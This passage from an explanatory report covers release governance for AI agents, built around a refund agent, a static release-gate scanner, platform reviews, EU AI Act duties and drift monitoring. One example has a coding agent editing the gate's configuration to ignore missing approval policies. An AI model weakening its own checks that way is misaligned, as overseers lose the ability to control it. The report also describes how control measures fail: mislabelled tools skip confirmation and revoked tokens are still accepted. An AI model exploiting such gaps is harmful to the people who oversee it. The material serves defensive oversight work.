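meanwhile     payments service rejects payout changes
              made with this token
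evidence      reviewer tried three payout changes, all rejected
ends          in 30 days, when the token expires
accepted by   head of payments
approved by   head of security
reopen if     a payout change succeeds, or anything
              attempts one with this token
```

If one of the reviewer's payout changes had succeeded, the team could not have received its exception, because no manager can accept a prohibited action, even for 30 days.

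### A static gate: Agents Shipgate

Agents Shipgate automates the comparison step. It reads a manifest called `shipgate.yaml` and files that describe the agent's tools, such as MCP exports, OpenAPI specifications and code from common agent frameworks. It checks the files without running the agent, calling its tools or using a language model. According to the *FAQ* (2026) from Three Moons Lab, which makes the scanner, fixed rules classify each tool by its request type, its MCP labels and keywords in its name, description and scopes. The same files therefore always produce the same decision.

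The four possible decisions are passed, review required, blocked and insufficient evidence. The last is sensible because a scanner that couldn't read half the tools might otherwise report no problems.

The scanner reports 2 critical, 14 high and 2 medium findings on the package's sample refund agent. Both critical findings concern the refund tool, which has no declared approval policy and no evidence that repeated calls are safe. Other findings include a missing maximum amount, a wildcard tool source and broad scopes. Three Moons Lab's *Your AI agent has a tool surface. It needs a release gate* also treats a read-only prompt combined with a write tool as a reason to block a release. All five problems in release 2.4 therefore have a published counterpart.

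The scanner's settings determine whether a finding stops the build. In advisory mode, the default, the scanner reports problems but lets the build continue, so the sample agent's run ends with a success code even though the decision is "blocked". Strict mode fails the build, but by default only for critical findings. The sample's missing maximum, wildcard and broad scopes all rank below critical, so strict mode would let through a release with only those three findings. Teams can lower the threshold to include high findings, and should do so for an agent that pays out money.

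A team that adopts the scanner on an existing project can save the current findings as a baseline, and strict mode then fails only on new ones. This makes adoption practical, but a wildcard already in the project would stay in the baseline unnoticed. The team should give each accepted finding an owner and an end date, as it would for any other exception.

The scanner also flags changes to its own rules, which may be its most useful check as AI writes more of the code. Three Moons Lab's *Review AI-generated agent PRs by capability, not by line count* gives the example of a coding agent that edits `shipgate.yaml` to ignore missing approval policies. The coding agent may draft setup files and make mechanical fixes, but a person must approve scopes, approval rules, waivers and any edit to the gate.

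It detects only tools that the team declares or that it can find in the files, so it misses tools that a program creates while running. Because it matches keywords, it can also produce long lists of findings. Three Moons Lab reports hundreds of them for DigitalOcean's public interface, which has about 600 operations. A buyer should ask how it compares with flagging everything, as with the scanner that Zhao and colleagues tested. The project dates only from April 2026, so there is little independent experience with it.

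Three Moons Lab says that the scanner does not verify what the agent does when it runs, and adds in *Agents Shipgate is the merge verifier for AI-generated agent PRs* that the scanner is neither a security audit nor a certificate of safety.

### Whether evaluations can serve as a release gate

Three Moons Lab argues that evaluations (tests of the agent's behavior on prepared inputs) are not release gates. The company's scanner is free, but it is exploring a hosted service for organizations, so it has an interest in convincing companies that tests are not enough.

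Part of the argument is right. Tests that passed yesterday don't cover a tool that an engineer adds today. In release 2.4, the old tests would have kept passing even though `give_credit` could hand out any amount. Evaluations are also slow and noisy. If an agent fails on 1% of tickets and the gate requires 60 different tickets without a failure, the agent would pass about 55% of the time, so a second run could easily give a different result.

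The argument fails for changes that affect an agent's judgment, such as the ambiguous prompt edit about "the customer's account". Agents Shipgate doesn't assess prompt quality, so it could pass that release. A behavior test would be much more likely to catch the problem.

Three Moons Lab's *What's in a release-readiness report?*, which the company published to promote the scanner, shows the same gap. It describes a scan of a customer-service agent from Anthropic's public examples. The agent has three tools, one of which cancels orders, and the scan produced 13 findings. A developer could clear nine of them just by adding lines to the manifest, such as an owner's name or a statement that cancellations need approval. The other four needed small edits to the tool schemas and the prompt. The status then changed to "pass", although the company acknowledges that the model's behavior had not changed.

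That sequence doesn't show that cancellations now require a person's confirmation. The new line in the manifest is still useful because it gives the reviewer a specific claim to test, but a reviewer who stopped at "pass" would have approved the claim without testing it.

In its own comparison, Three Moons Lab describes evaluations as running on a schedule or once per release, and warns against removing any of the other safeguards. This suggests running the static check on every proposed change and the behavior tests on each release candidate, with a failure threshold that the company sets beforehand. Either should be able to block the release.

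### Reviews that platforms impose on outside developers

Companies that list other developers' products have their own approval requirements, and Salesforce's requirements for Agentforce, its agent platform, are the most detailed. Developers submit a working test environment, documentation and scan reports. Salesforce's security team typically tests a product for three to four weeks, then marks it "approved" or "not approved". Retesting a product that failed typically takes another two to three weeks.

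Salesforce describes its security review as black-box and time-limited, and tells developers to treat the findings as examples and look for other instances themselves. Approval therefore means the testers found nothing disqualifying in the time they had.

Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Prompts* forbids secrets in prompts. A prompt may not ask users for passwords or API keys, though it may ask for a one-time code to verify who they are. Developers must also defend against prompt injection, but Salesforce leaves the method to them because the guidance is still changing.

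The rules for actions, Agentforce's equivalent of tools, are more concrete. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* requires developers to classify each action as public or private. A private action returns nonpublic data or does something sensitive, such as changing records. If a customer-facing agent can use a private action, the action must require a verified customer identity and access only that customer's data. In Salesforce's example, which is almost exactly the fix the refund agent's `read_order` needed, the customer enters an order number, but the platform's verification step supplies the identity, which the customer can't edit. The action then searches only that customer's orders.

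Salesforce also requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes company data or takes a sensitive action. This rule protects users from mistakes made in their name, but it fits the refund agent badly because a customer asking for a refund will always confirm it. The company could comply fully and still have no control over refunds.

OpenAI and Anthropic review plugins and connectors, which add tools to an assistant that already exists.

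| | OpenAI plugins | Anthropic connectors |
|---|---|---|
| Review before listing | Automated checks, then a review team | An automatic scan. Staff test each tool only for the "Verified" label |
| What the developer supplies | A test account if users must sign in, a video, five cases where the plugin should work and three where it should not act | Confirmation that the developer has run every tool, and test access if a reviewer asks |
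| Catch-all tools | No general tool that hides operations from review | No single tool that both reads and writes |
| Money transfers | Forbidden | Forbidden without written permission |
| Tool changes after listing | Daily scans, which hold back flagged changes | The developer can change tools without resubmitting |

The three negative cases in OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* show what a developer thinks the plugin should not do. Three clean runs can't establish how reliably the plugin stays within those limits, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic also warns that its Verified label is not a security audit.

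Anthropic and OpenAI both require developers to label tools as read-only or destructive. In Claude, Anthropic lets read-only tools run without asking the user each time, while destructive tools always prompt. A developer who labels a file-deleting tool as read-only could remove that confirmation. Neither OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* nor the MCP specification treats such labels as a substitute for enforced controls.

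These reviews would give the refund company little evidence about its riskiest tool, `issue_refund`. The tool would probably fall under both bans on money transfers, so neither company would test it. Approval of a supplier's tracking connector would provide some evidence, but the supplier runs the server and can change the code without changing the description.

### OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs

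OpenAI's August 2026 guide ends with seven actions for deciding which agents are ready for production or wider use. The table separates what a reviewer can accept in writing from what someone has to demonstrate.

| Action | What a document can show | What needs a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Know your agents | Each agent's owner, purpose, access and possible actions | That no unlisted agent is running, for instance by searching for credentials in use |
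| Prioritize by potential impact | The damage estimate and the tier | That the controls behind the estimate work |
| Set a clear expansion gate | Failure and abuse scenarios, what could influence the agent and which actions need approval | Nothing further, until the company relies on those approvals |
| Keep authority scoped to the task | The scopes and when they expire | That a payment waits for an independent check |
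| Test safeguards under realistic conditions | The test plan | That malicious instructions and improper tool calls cause no harm, and that responders can stop the agent |
| Reassess meaningful changes | The list of changes that trigger a new review | That a newly added tool stays unusable until someone has reviewed it |
| Plan for intervention | Who responds, and how | That responders can trace an action, stop the work and revoke access |

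A company could fill in the middle column in an afternoon, and the file would look complete. Most of the right-hand column requires a test environment and help from whoever runs the payment system, so a team under deadline pressure is likely to leave it until last.

The last action is the easiest to demonstrate badly. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent may leave a token valid at another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already in progress. A drill for the refund agent should therefore test stopping and revocation separately. A tester could start a batch of refunds in the test environment, stop the agent halfway and try to make another refund with its token. In a second run, the tester could revoke the token while the agent is working and check the payments log for later refunds. If any refund goes through after the stop or the revocation, the release should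 go back to the team.

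## How governance reviewers, auditors and buyers use the evidence

Governance reviewers, who usually come from risk, legal or compliance teams, can reject the job the business has chosen for the agent, while security reviewers mostly accept that job and check whether the limits hold. A drill that stops a batch of refunds halfway shows that the company can take away the agent's authority, but not that the agent should have had it. Governance reviewers also establish who answers for the agent, who accepts the remaining risk, and which laws and contracts apply.

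### Whether an agent should do the job

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consulting firm Capgemini, proposes a test for whether to use an agent. An agent is probably appropriate if the company can state the goal and the constraints but not the steps. If the company can script every step in advance, ordinary automation is more predictable and easier to maintain.

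Part of the refund agent's work fails this test. When a signed-in customer reports a lost parcel worth less than $100 and the carrier confirms the loss, a fixed rule can pay the refund. The company needs a model only for tickets that someone has to interpret. A governance reviewer could approve the agent for a smaller job and have a script pay the confirmed losses. Customers would have to pick their order from a menu, but no injected instruction could influence the script's payments.

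The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, separates factors that make a mistake more harmful from those that make it more likely. The refund agent's mistakes would be more harmful because it reads home addresses and its payments are hard to reverse. Its short, similar tasks make mistakes less likely, but the fact that strangers write the tickets makes them more likely.

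The framework includes a case study of Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles its internal IT tickets. Dayos scored each type of ticket by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

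The method is sensible, but the password example shows how it can go wrong. Staff can reverse a password reset, but they may not be able to reverse what an attacker does with the account in the meantime. The score should cover an action's consequences as well as the action itself. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year on software licenses but no error rate, so readers can't tell from it whether Dayos set the right limits.

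### Who answers for the agent and who accepts the risk

One named owner may not be enough, because the World Economic Forum wants a named person for each of five decisions. The refund company might divide them like this.

| Decision | Owner | Evidence the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Define the agent's job | Head of customer support | Purpose, prompts and prohibited actions |
| Grant or expand its authority | Head of payments | Tools, scopes and the limits in the payment system |
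| Accept the remaining risk | Head of payments for money, another executive for privacy | Test results and the damage estimate |
| Supervise consequential actions | Team lead on shift | The confirmation policy and the facts behind each request |
| Approve material changes | Head of security | A comparison of the old and new versions |

The people who assess a risk can be different from those who accept it. At PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, a technology risk team advises on controls for a report-writing agent, but the owner of the use case remains accountable for using it responsibly.

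IMDA tells organizations to decide whether they can tolerate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. It sets no threshold, so someone has to work out what the test results would mean in practice. In the refund agent's test record, two of 300 runs disclosed somebody else's address. At 2,000 tickets a day, that rate of 0.7% would mean about 13 disclosures daily. Because the test was small, the true figure for similar tickets could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 48 a day. The rate on real tickets should be lower, because a third of the test tickets contained injected instructions, but nobody knows how much lower.

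The head of payments can reasonably accept up to $10,000 a day in wrong refunds, since the company bears that loss. But if the agent discloses a customer's address, the harm falls on someone who never agreed to the risk. A manager can't accept that risk on the customer's behalf, and data-protection law may limit what the company can accept. The governance reviewer might therefore send the release back for a stronger privacy check even though it had passed every security test.

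### What the EU AI Act requires

If the company serves customers in the EU, it also has to determine whether the agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's most detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a 2026 amendment postponed them. Zhao gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. For products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery, Zhao gives August 2, 2028.

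An agent's risk class depends on what people use it for, not on how much it can do. Refunding customers for lost parcels is not an Annex III use, so the refund agent is not high-risk even though it moves money. If the shop later let the same agent decide which customers may pay in installments, the agent would probably be assessing creditworthiness, which is an Annex III use. A new paragraph in the prompt could make that change, so the owner needs to record the intended use and keep checking that the actual use matches it.

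An agent with a use listed in Annex III can still fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk and performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming documents. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market.

The Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, which is normally the company that develops the system and puts it into use under its own name. A company that builds a high-risk agent around a purchased model would usually be the provider of that agent. The table shows how far ordinary release evidence would meet the duties on technical documentation (Article 11), logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14).

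| Release evidence | Duty it helps to meet | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and scopes | Technical documentation of the system's design, versions and links to other software | How much detail to give, because the Act doesn't mention prompts or scopes by name |
| Prohibited actions | Technical documentation of foreseeable risks | Whether anything enforces the bans |
| Test results | Technical documentation of test methods, with dated and signed reports | Whether the results still apply after a change |
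| Sample log entries | Logging, since the system must be able to record events automatically | Which records would settle a particular claim |
| Confirmation policy | Human oversight by people who understand the system's limits and can intervene | Whether approvers read the requests |
| Named owner | The duty of the company using the system to assign competent overseers | Whether the overseers have time to do it |

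Oversight is the hardest of these to document. A policy that sends every large decision to a person looks compliant even if that person approves requests without reading them. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. A company could add those figures to the file. An auditor would learn more from a median response time of four seconds than from the policy, because it suggests that people aren't reading the requests.

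Outside the high-risk class, the Act still requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Consumer and data-protection law also apply to the refund agent. Contracts can be stricter than any of these laws. For example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions on money transfers by listed add-ons bind developers who accept their terms, regardless of how the Act treats refunds.

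### What official guidance asks for

No law requires companies to follow the guidance below, but a customer or insurer may write parts of it into a contract.

The strictest advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on May 1. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that organizations consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of automating it.

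The agencies advise starting agents on low-risk tasks and expanding gradually, and this sequence best reconciles two parts of their guidance. Read literally, one part would rule out the refund agent, because it pays out money and reads home addresses. But the agencies also recommend requiring both a person's approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. The refund company could first let the agent answer tracking questions, then have it draft refunds for staff to issue, and let it issue refunds without approval only after measuring how often its drafts were wrong.

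Several of the recommendations would change the evidence file. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want policies to define legal accountability and risk ownership, and to set explicit "do-not-do" rules that the agent can't override. They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. A fixed $100 threshold in the refund tool meets that last recommendation, but a prompt instruction to "ask a team lead if you are unsure" doesn't, because it leaves the decision to the model.

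Singapore's framework allows more discretion. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026 and updated it in June. It suggests human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments and outgoing messages, but accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale and lets organizations choose which checkpoints matter. The refund company can therefore let small refunds, such as $20, through without approval and remain consistent with the framework, provided it can explain the threshold.

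The World Economic Forum's main proposal is a written authorization for each deployment, which it calls the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. It has seven sections:

- **A.** The agent's identity, purpose and boundaries
- **B.** The workflow, users, data and jurisdictions
- **C.** Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with an approver for each consequential one
- **D.** The controls that enforce those limits
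- **E.** Test evidence, and the results needed before the agent gets more authority
- **F.** Monitoring, incidents and a log of changes
- **G.** Sign-offs and dates for renewed approval

A profile covers one workflow, so an agent that handles refunds in one department and supplier invoices in another needs two profiles. The deployment owner and the risk owner must both approve the draft before the team builds the live version. The profile makes a good table of contents for a governance file, and the paper that proposes it says its sections can document compliance with the AI Act's oversight duty. The paper calls the profile an early contribution that will need revision, and reports no measurements of whether companies that use it have fewer incidents.

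### The missing fields in NIST's draft

A shared format would let buyers compare agents from different suppliers, but NIST's AI 300-1 draft covers only datasets and models. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) defines a model as its architecture and parameters, so the definition excludes even a safety filter that a supplier always ships with the model.

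They give two reasons for stopping there. Documentation practice for whole systems is less mature, so there is little published work to base a standard on. They also found no principled way to include some of the surrounding components and exclude others. If the template covered the safety filter, for example, it would be hard to justify omitting the tools or the approval step.

The gap is clear when the refund agent's evidence is set beside the two formats.

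| Release evidence | World Economic Forum profile | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | No section of their own | No field |
| Tool surface | Section D | No field |
| Permission scopes | Sections C and D | No field |
| Confirmation policy | Section C | No field |
| Prohibited actions | Section C | "Out-of-Scope Use", for the model |
| Test results | Section E | "Evaluation", for the model |
| Named owner | Sections A and G | "Point of Contact", for the model |

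The fields that do match describe the model rather than the agent. A model's supplier might list medical diagnosis as an out-of-scope use, but it can't know that one customer's agent must never refund more than $500. The same model may serve thousands of agents with different rules.

The draft lets any interested party write a profile that adds fields, so an industry group could define one for approval rules, covering the action, the approver and the details that the approval fixes. This would be a workaround, because Amironesei and Dunietz designed profiles to extend the dataset and model templates. Until suppliers agree on such a profile, a buyer comparing two agents has to work out whether "human approval" means the same thing in both files.

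CADE, a civil-society project, reports in *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* that the center asked for clearer guidance on whole systems in its comments on an earlier outline. NIST took comments on the July draft until September 16, 2026 and plans a revision that may be final. The revised text will then go to a standards committee as a proposal. It will remain voluntary, and its "shall" statements bind only organizations that claim to conform.

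### What developers publish

A buyer's first source of evidence is whatever the supplier has made public, which is often very little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had disclosed by the end of 2025.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Had a system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Disclosed no internal safety results | 25 |
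| Had no public information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Had no documented default of telling people that they were dealing with an AI | 21 |

The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Another passage in the paper counts only two dedicated cards, so the classification seems to have involved some judgment. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty. The share of empty entries was 66% for enterprise agents, the kind a company might buy for customer support, and 44% for chat agents.

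An agent with an empty entry may still have been tested. Staufer and colleagues used public sources and correspondence with developers, and ran no safety tests themselves. They wrote "None found" where they saw no information and "None" only where they had confirmed an absence. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had carried out penetration tests on its agents, but published neither the method nor the results. The AI Agent Index website similarly warns that Chinese developers with no published safety documents may still do safety work.

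The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded at all, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A developer with good private evidence could easily have mentioned it, so silence counts slightly against a developer, but companies ignore researchers' emails for many reasons. It is more certain that outsiders couldn't check most of these products and that buyers who want evidence have to ask for it.

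The counts are also almost a year old. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published system cards with extensive tests of agent behavior, so their products might do better in a new count. Anyone doing that count will have to decide whether a model's system card is evidence about every agent built on that model. The index also leaves out agents built for a single domain, so it provides little evidence about specialized refund agents.

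### What buyers and auditors should ask for

Enterprise suppliers often answer safety questions with certificates such as SOC 2, an audit of a company's general security controls. Staufer and colleagues found that these suppliers mostly treat safety as compliance and data security. A certificate can support a claim that the supplier controls access to its servers, but it doesn't show how often the agent pays refunds that customers aren't owed.

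IMDA advises buyers to settle security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection in the contract. They should also ask how the supplier handles data, whether each agent has its own identity, and whether the system logs tool calls. If the answers are poor, the buyer can choose another product, build its own or give the agent less to do. The drug company MSD takes the last option by default, confining agents in purchased software to the supplier's own product. MSD reasons that suppliers test agents within their own systems and may not have tested actions that cross into other companies' systems.

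Buyers can also borrow a method from auditors. Before accepting an assignment, an auditor checks that suitable criteria exist and that the necessary evidence can be obtained. Zhao adapts this check to agents, treating a claim as auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

Suppose a supplier promises that "a human approves all large refunds". Nobody could check that sentence as it stands, but the buyer could ask for this version:

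```
claim     a team lead approved every refund above $100
          before payment
policy    refund policy, version 3
covers    all refunds the agent paid, March 1 to 31
records   payments log, written by the payment system
          grants, written by the authorization server
rule      true if every refund above $100 in a complete
          payments log has an earlier grant for the same
          order and amount; false if any lacks one and the
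          grant records are complete; otherwise undecided
```

Writing the claim this way exposes problems before anyone signs. The supplier may have no record of grants, only of clicks in its own chat window. It may keep the payments log for only two weeks, or refuse to show it to customers. The buyer can negotiate for the records, or lower the agent's limit to an amount the buyer is willing to lose without proof of approval.

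## Keeping the evidence accurate after release

Release evidence describes one version of an agent, and that version may not stay in use for long. The company's engineers can change the agent, and a supplier can change it without telling them.

In spring 2026, some users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the models. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks. On March 26, it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the code clear it on every later turn, so the agent kept working while losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of the model's messages.

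The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test. The prompt line passed weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop on one evaluation showed up only in a broader set run after users complained. A release file that recorded only the model's name would have shown no change.

### Changes that call for a new review

For the refund agent, eight kinds of change could make approved evidence false.

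| Change | How the company can detect it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The version named in each response | All behavior tests, including attacks |
| Edited prompt | A hash of the assembled prompt | The reading of the changed text, and behavior tests on the old and new prompts |
| Updated tool description | A hash of the definitions the server delivers | The same as for a prompt, plus confirmation from the tool's owner that its effect is unchanged |
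| Added write action | A comparison of the server's tool list with the approved list | The inventory entry, coverage table, tool combinations and damage estimate, then behavior tests |
| Wider scope | The authorization server's record of what each token allows | The permission comparison, damage estimate and attempts at each prohibited action |
| Relaxed approval rule | A hash of the policy, and the share of refunds paid without approval | The damage estimate, acceptance of the risk, and an attempt to get paid without approval |
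| New data source | The list of sources, checked against network logs | The threat model, plus injection and privacy tests |
| New memory | A hash of the rules for what the agent stores, and a sample of the contents | Long-session tests, and tests with false entries planted in memory |

An added write action is the easiest change to miss, because it can arrive through a connector the company has already approved. OpenAI recommends keeping such actions disabled until their owner has reviewed them.

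Hashes also can't show whether people follow an approval rule. *KYA* (2026), a design for monitoring agents, therefore compares the declared level of human oversight with what happened on each run. If the policy requires a team lead to approve refunds above $100 but the payments log shows that several were paid without approval, the rule has changed in practice.

How much to repeat depends on what each piece of evidence relied on. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes storing those dependencies with the evidence, including the policy, tools, model, data and authority behind it. After a change, the reviewer marks each item as unchanged, in need of revalidation, stale or unknown. The company may reuse only unchanged items whose dependencies are all known. For example, a new model makes the refund agent's 300 test runs stale, but not the test in which the payments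 service rejected a $501 refund. If nobody knows what a result depended on, the review has to cover more. Koch provides a design and reference code, but no evidence yet that the design reduces errors in production.

A single retest after a change proves little, because an agent's results vary even when nothing changes. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) ran an unchanged financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions. From one run to the next, 15 to 28 of the scoring criteria switched between pass and fail. The agent's automated improvement process accepted changes based on a single run, including one that raised the number of criteria passed by seven, although two runs of the unchanged agent had also differed by seven. The refund team should run the old version several times to measure its normal variation, then run the new version the same number of times.

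Releasing changes one at a time also helps. Anthropic's three changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline. At first, the company had trouble distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and releases riskier changes gradually.

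### Pinning and fingerprints, step by step

Pinning a component fixes it to an exact version. A fingerprint, usually a hash, shows whether the running component is the one the reviewers approved.

1. The team pins everything it controls. The release file names an exact model version instead of an alias, the version of each software package, and settings such as reasoning effort.
2. Software puts the prompts, tool definitions and policies into a standard form and computes a hash of each. Without the standard form, a harmless reordering of fields would look like a change.
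3. The security team stores these hashes where the agent's developers can't edit them.
4. The running agent's software computes the same hashes from what it has loaded and reports them, along with the model version named in the latest response.
5. A gateway outside the agent compares the two sets and blocks the agent or alerts someone if they differ.
6. The gateway checks again just before a consequential action. Koch recommends this because the version, the policy or the approval may have changed since the first check.

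For release 2.4 of the refund agent, the comparison might look like this:

```
item               approved            running
model              exact version       same version
main prompt        3b9e                3b9e
tool definitions   a512                d40c     MISMATCH
approval policy    77d0                77d0
settings           e8c1                e8c1
```

Published designs differ on what should happen next. *Recursive Governance* (2026), written for banks, checks the prompt's hash every time the agent runs and suspends the agent if it doesn't match. *KYA* hashes 18 configuration fields, shows an operator what changed and asks for a review. Suspension suits an agent that moves money, although the refund agent could still read tickets and pass them to staff while refunds are suspended. Small changes need quick approval, because the team will want to switch the check off if a corrected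 typo stops refunds all night.

The harness should compute the fingerprint by hashing the assembled instructions just before it inserts the ticket, for each combination of templates and settings that the reviewers approved. A hash of the prompt file would have missed the July 2025 Grok incident, in which a code update put old instructions back into use. A hash of the complete request would differ for every ticket because the request contains the customer's message.

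The harness must also recompute the hash, because if it only repeats the approved value, the two will always match. A comparison at run time would have flagged the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, unless the person who made it could also change the approved hash.

### What a company can't pin

A remote tool can change its behavior while its name, description and version number stay the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven stopped giving their recorded responses, although their version pins had not changed. A hash of the tool's definition would not have detected any of these changes. A different response isn't necessarily malicious or wrong.

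*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), which compared successive versions of 8,900 MCP servers, notes that the public registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so it doesn't show when what a tool does has changed. According to *MCP-38*, the client software in use in early 2026 did not warn users when a tool's definition changed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed registry descriptions for 89 days, concludes that concentrating checks on servers that have changed before leaves too many other changes unchecked. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and rechecking everything periodically.

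Chen and colleagues propose testing a tool's behavior directly. When the company approves a tool, it records the tool's responses to a set of inputs. Later it sends a secret selection of those inputs again and compares the responses. In a trial in which tools had changed while their descriptions stayed the same, this reduced the number of tasks with corrupted data from 15 of 16 to 9. The agent's success rate stayed the same, so a company watching only that rate would have missed the corruption.

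The refund company could test `get_tracking` this way with a few old parcels whose status will never change. The test can't detect a tool that returns correct answers while secretly copying data elsewhere, or a change that none of the test inputs triggers. It also suits `issue_refund` poorly, because each live test would issue a real refund.

A hosted model can change too. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that customers have no practical way to check that a provider still serves the version it names. They monitored 189 model services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Their method sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the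 services they could reach through one large gateway returned those probabilities.

A later method needs only the model's output text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for inputs on which two answers are almost equally likely, because even a small change in the model can change which one it gives. They tried this on 131 services.

These methods detect that something changed, but not what changed or whether it affects refunds. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains that a service can pass ordinary health checks while its hardware, routing or numerical precision changes, so the cause isn't always a new model. The refund team should therefore rerun its own test tickets after an alert.

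Retrieved data and memory are supposed to change, so a company can pin only the rules that govern them. It also needs limits that hold even if the model or a tool changes unnoticed, such as the payments service's $500 maximum.

### Rolling back, stopping and revoking

Rollback means returning to the last approved release. Anthropic reversed its prompt change after four days, fixed the memory bug after 15 and restored the old reasoning setting after 34. Restoring the old text is usually quick once someone has identified the problem, but identifying the memory bug took more than a week.

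To roll back the refund agent, the company has to restore its prompts, tools, settings, scopes and model together. If it restores only the prompts, the agent keeps any wider scope it received in the meantime. If the provider has retired the old model, the old test results don't cover the restored agent. The faulty version may also have stored false information in memory, which the restored version will then read. Rollback does not recover refunds already paid or recall emails already sent.

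In an emergency, stopping the agent and revoking its credentials are separate steps, because the harness runs the agent but the payments service accepts or rejects its token. If staff stop the harness at 2:00 but don't revoke a token that is valid until 3:00, another service that holds the token, or a thief who has copied it, can still request refunds for an hour.

Suppose staff revoke the payments token but leave the harness running. The agent can still send emails with its mail token, and the payments service may finish refunds it has already accepted. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. The company should therefore use short-lived tokens and be able to block the agent at the payments service.

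OpenAI divides the response into stopping, containing, recovering and learning, and recommends removing the narrowest risky capability. For the refund agent, responders would stop the work and revoke the tokens as they practiced in the pre-release drill, then repair wrong records and restore the approved release. Someone also has to decide in advance under what conditions the agent can resume, because responders will immediately face pressure to clear the waiting tickets.

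### Checking the claim that a person approves every external email

Fingerprints that match all month show only that the approved agent was running. To check a claim about what it did, an auditor needs run records. Zhao shows how an auditor would use these records in the hypothetical case of the document agent, whose firm says that a person approves every external email.

The firm's sentence doesn't specify a period or which records would settle it, so Zhao first rewrites it as an auditable claim.

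| What the claim must fix | Entry in the email case |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3. A signed-in person must approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it, through a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address from March 1 to 31, 2026 |
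| Records and their writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | The conditions for each of the three verdicts |

This claim is narrower than the firm's sentence. It leaves out emails without attachments, and a person may approve several documents for one recipient at once.

The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that even one email broke the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, proving it requires a grant log that is complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* only if the evidence shows that the records include every email in scope and that each one met the policy. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

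Zhao then considers five states of the evidence.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the configuration, which includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record emails |
| B | For one email, a grant approved at 10:02:11 and a delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment | This email met the policy. The claim still needs every other email to match |
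| C | A delivery to a press address, a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and no grant in a complete grant log | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | An email with no grant in any surviving record, and a grant log that lost that hour in a storage migration | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed agent log that verifies and lists three emails, and a gateway log that shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email, because people may also use the agent's account |

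State C contradicts the claim because a click in the agent's interface is not a grant. The user may still have wanted to send the email, and Zhao leaves intent and legal responsibility open.

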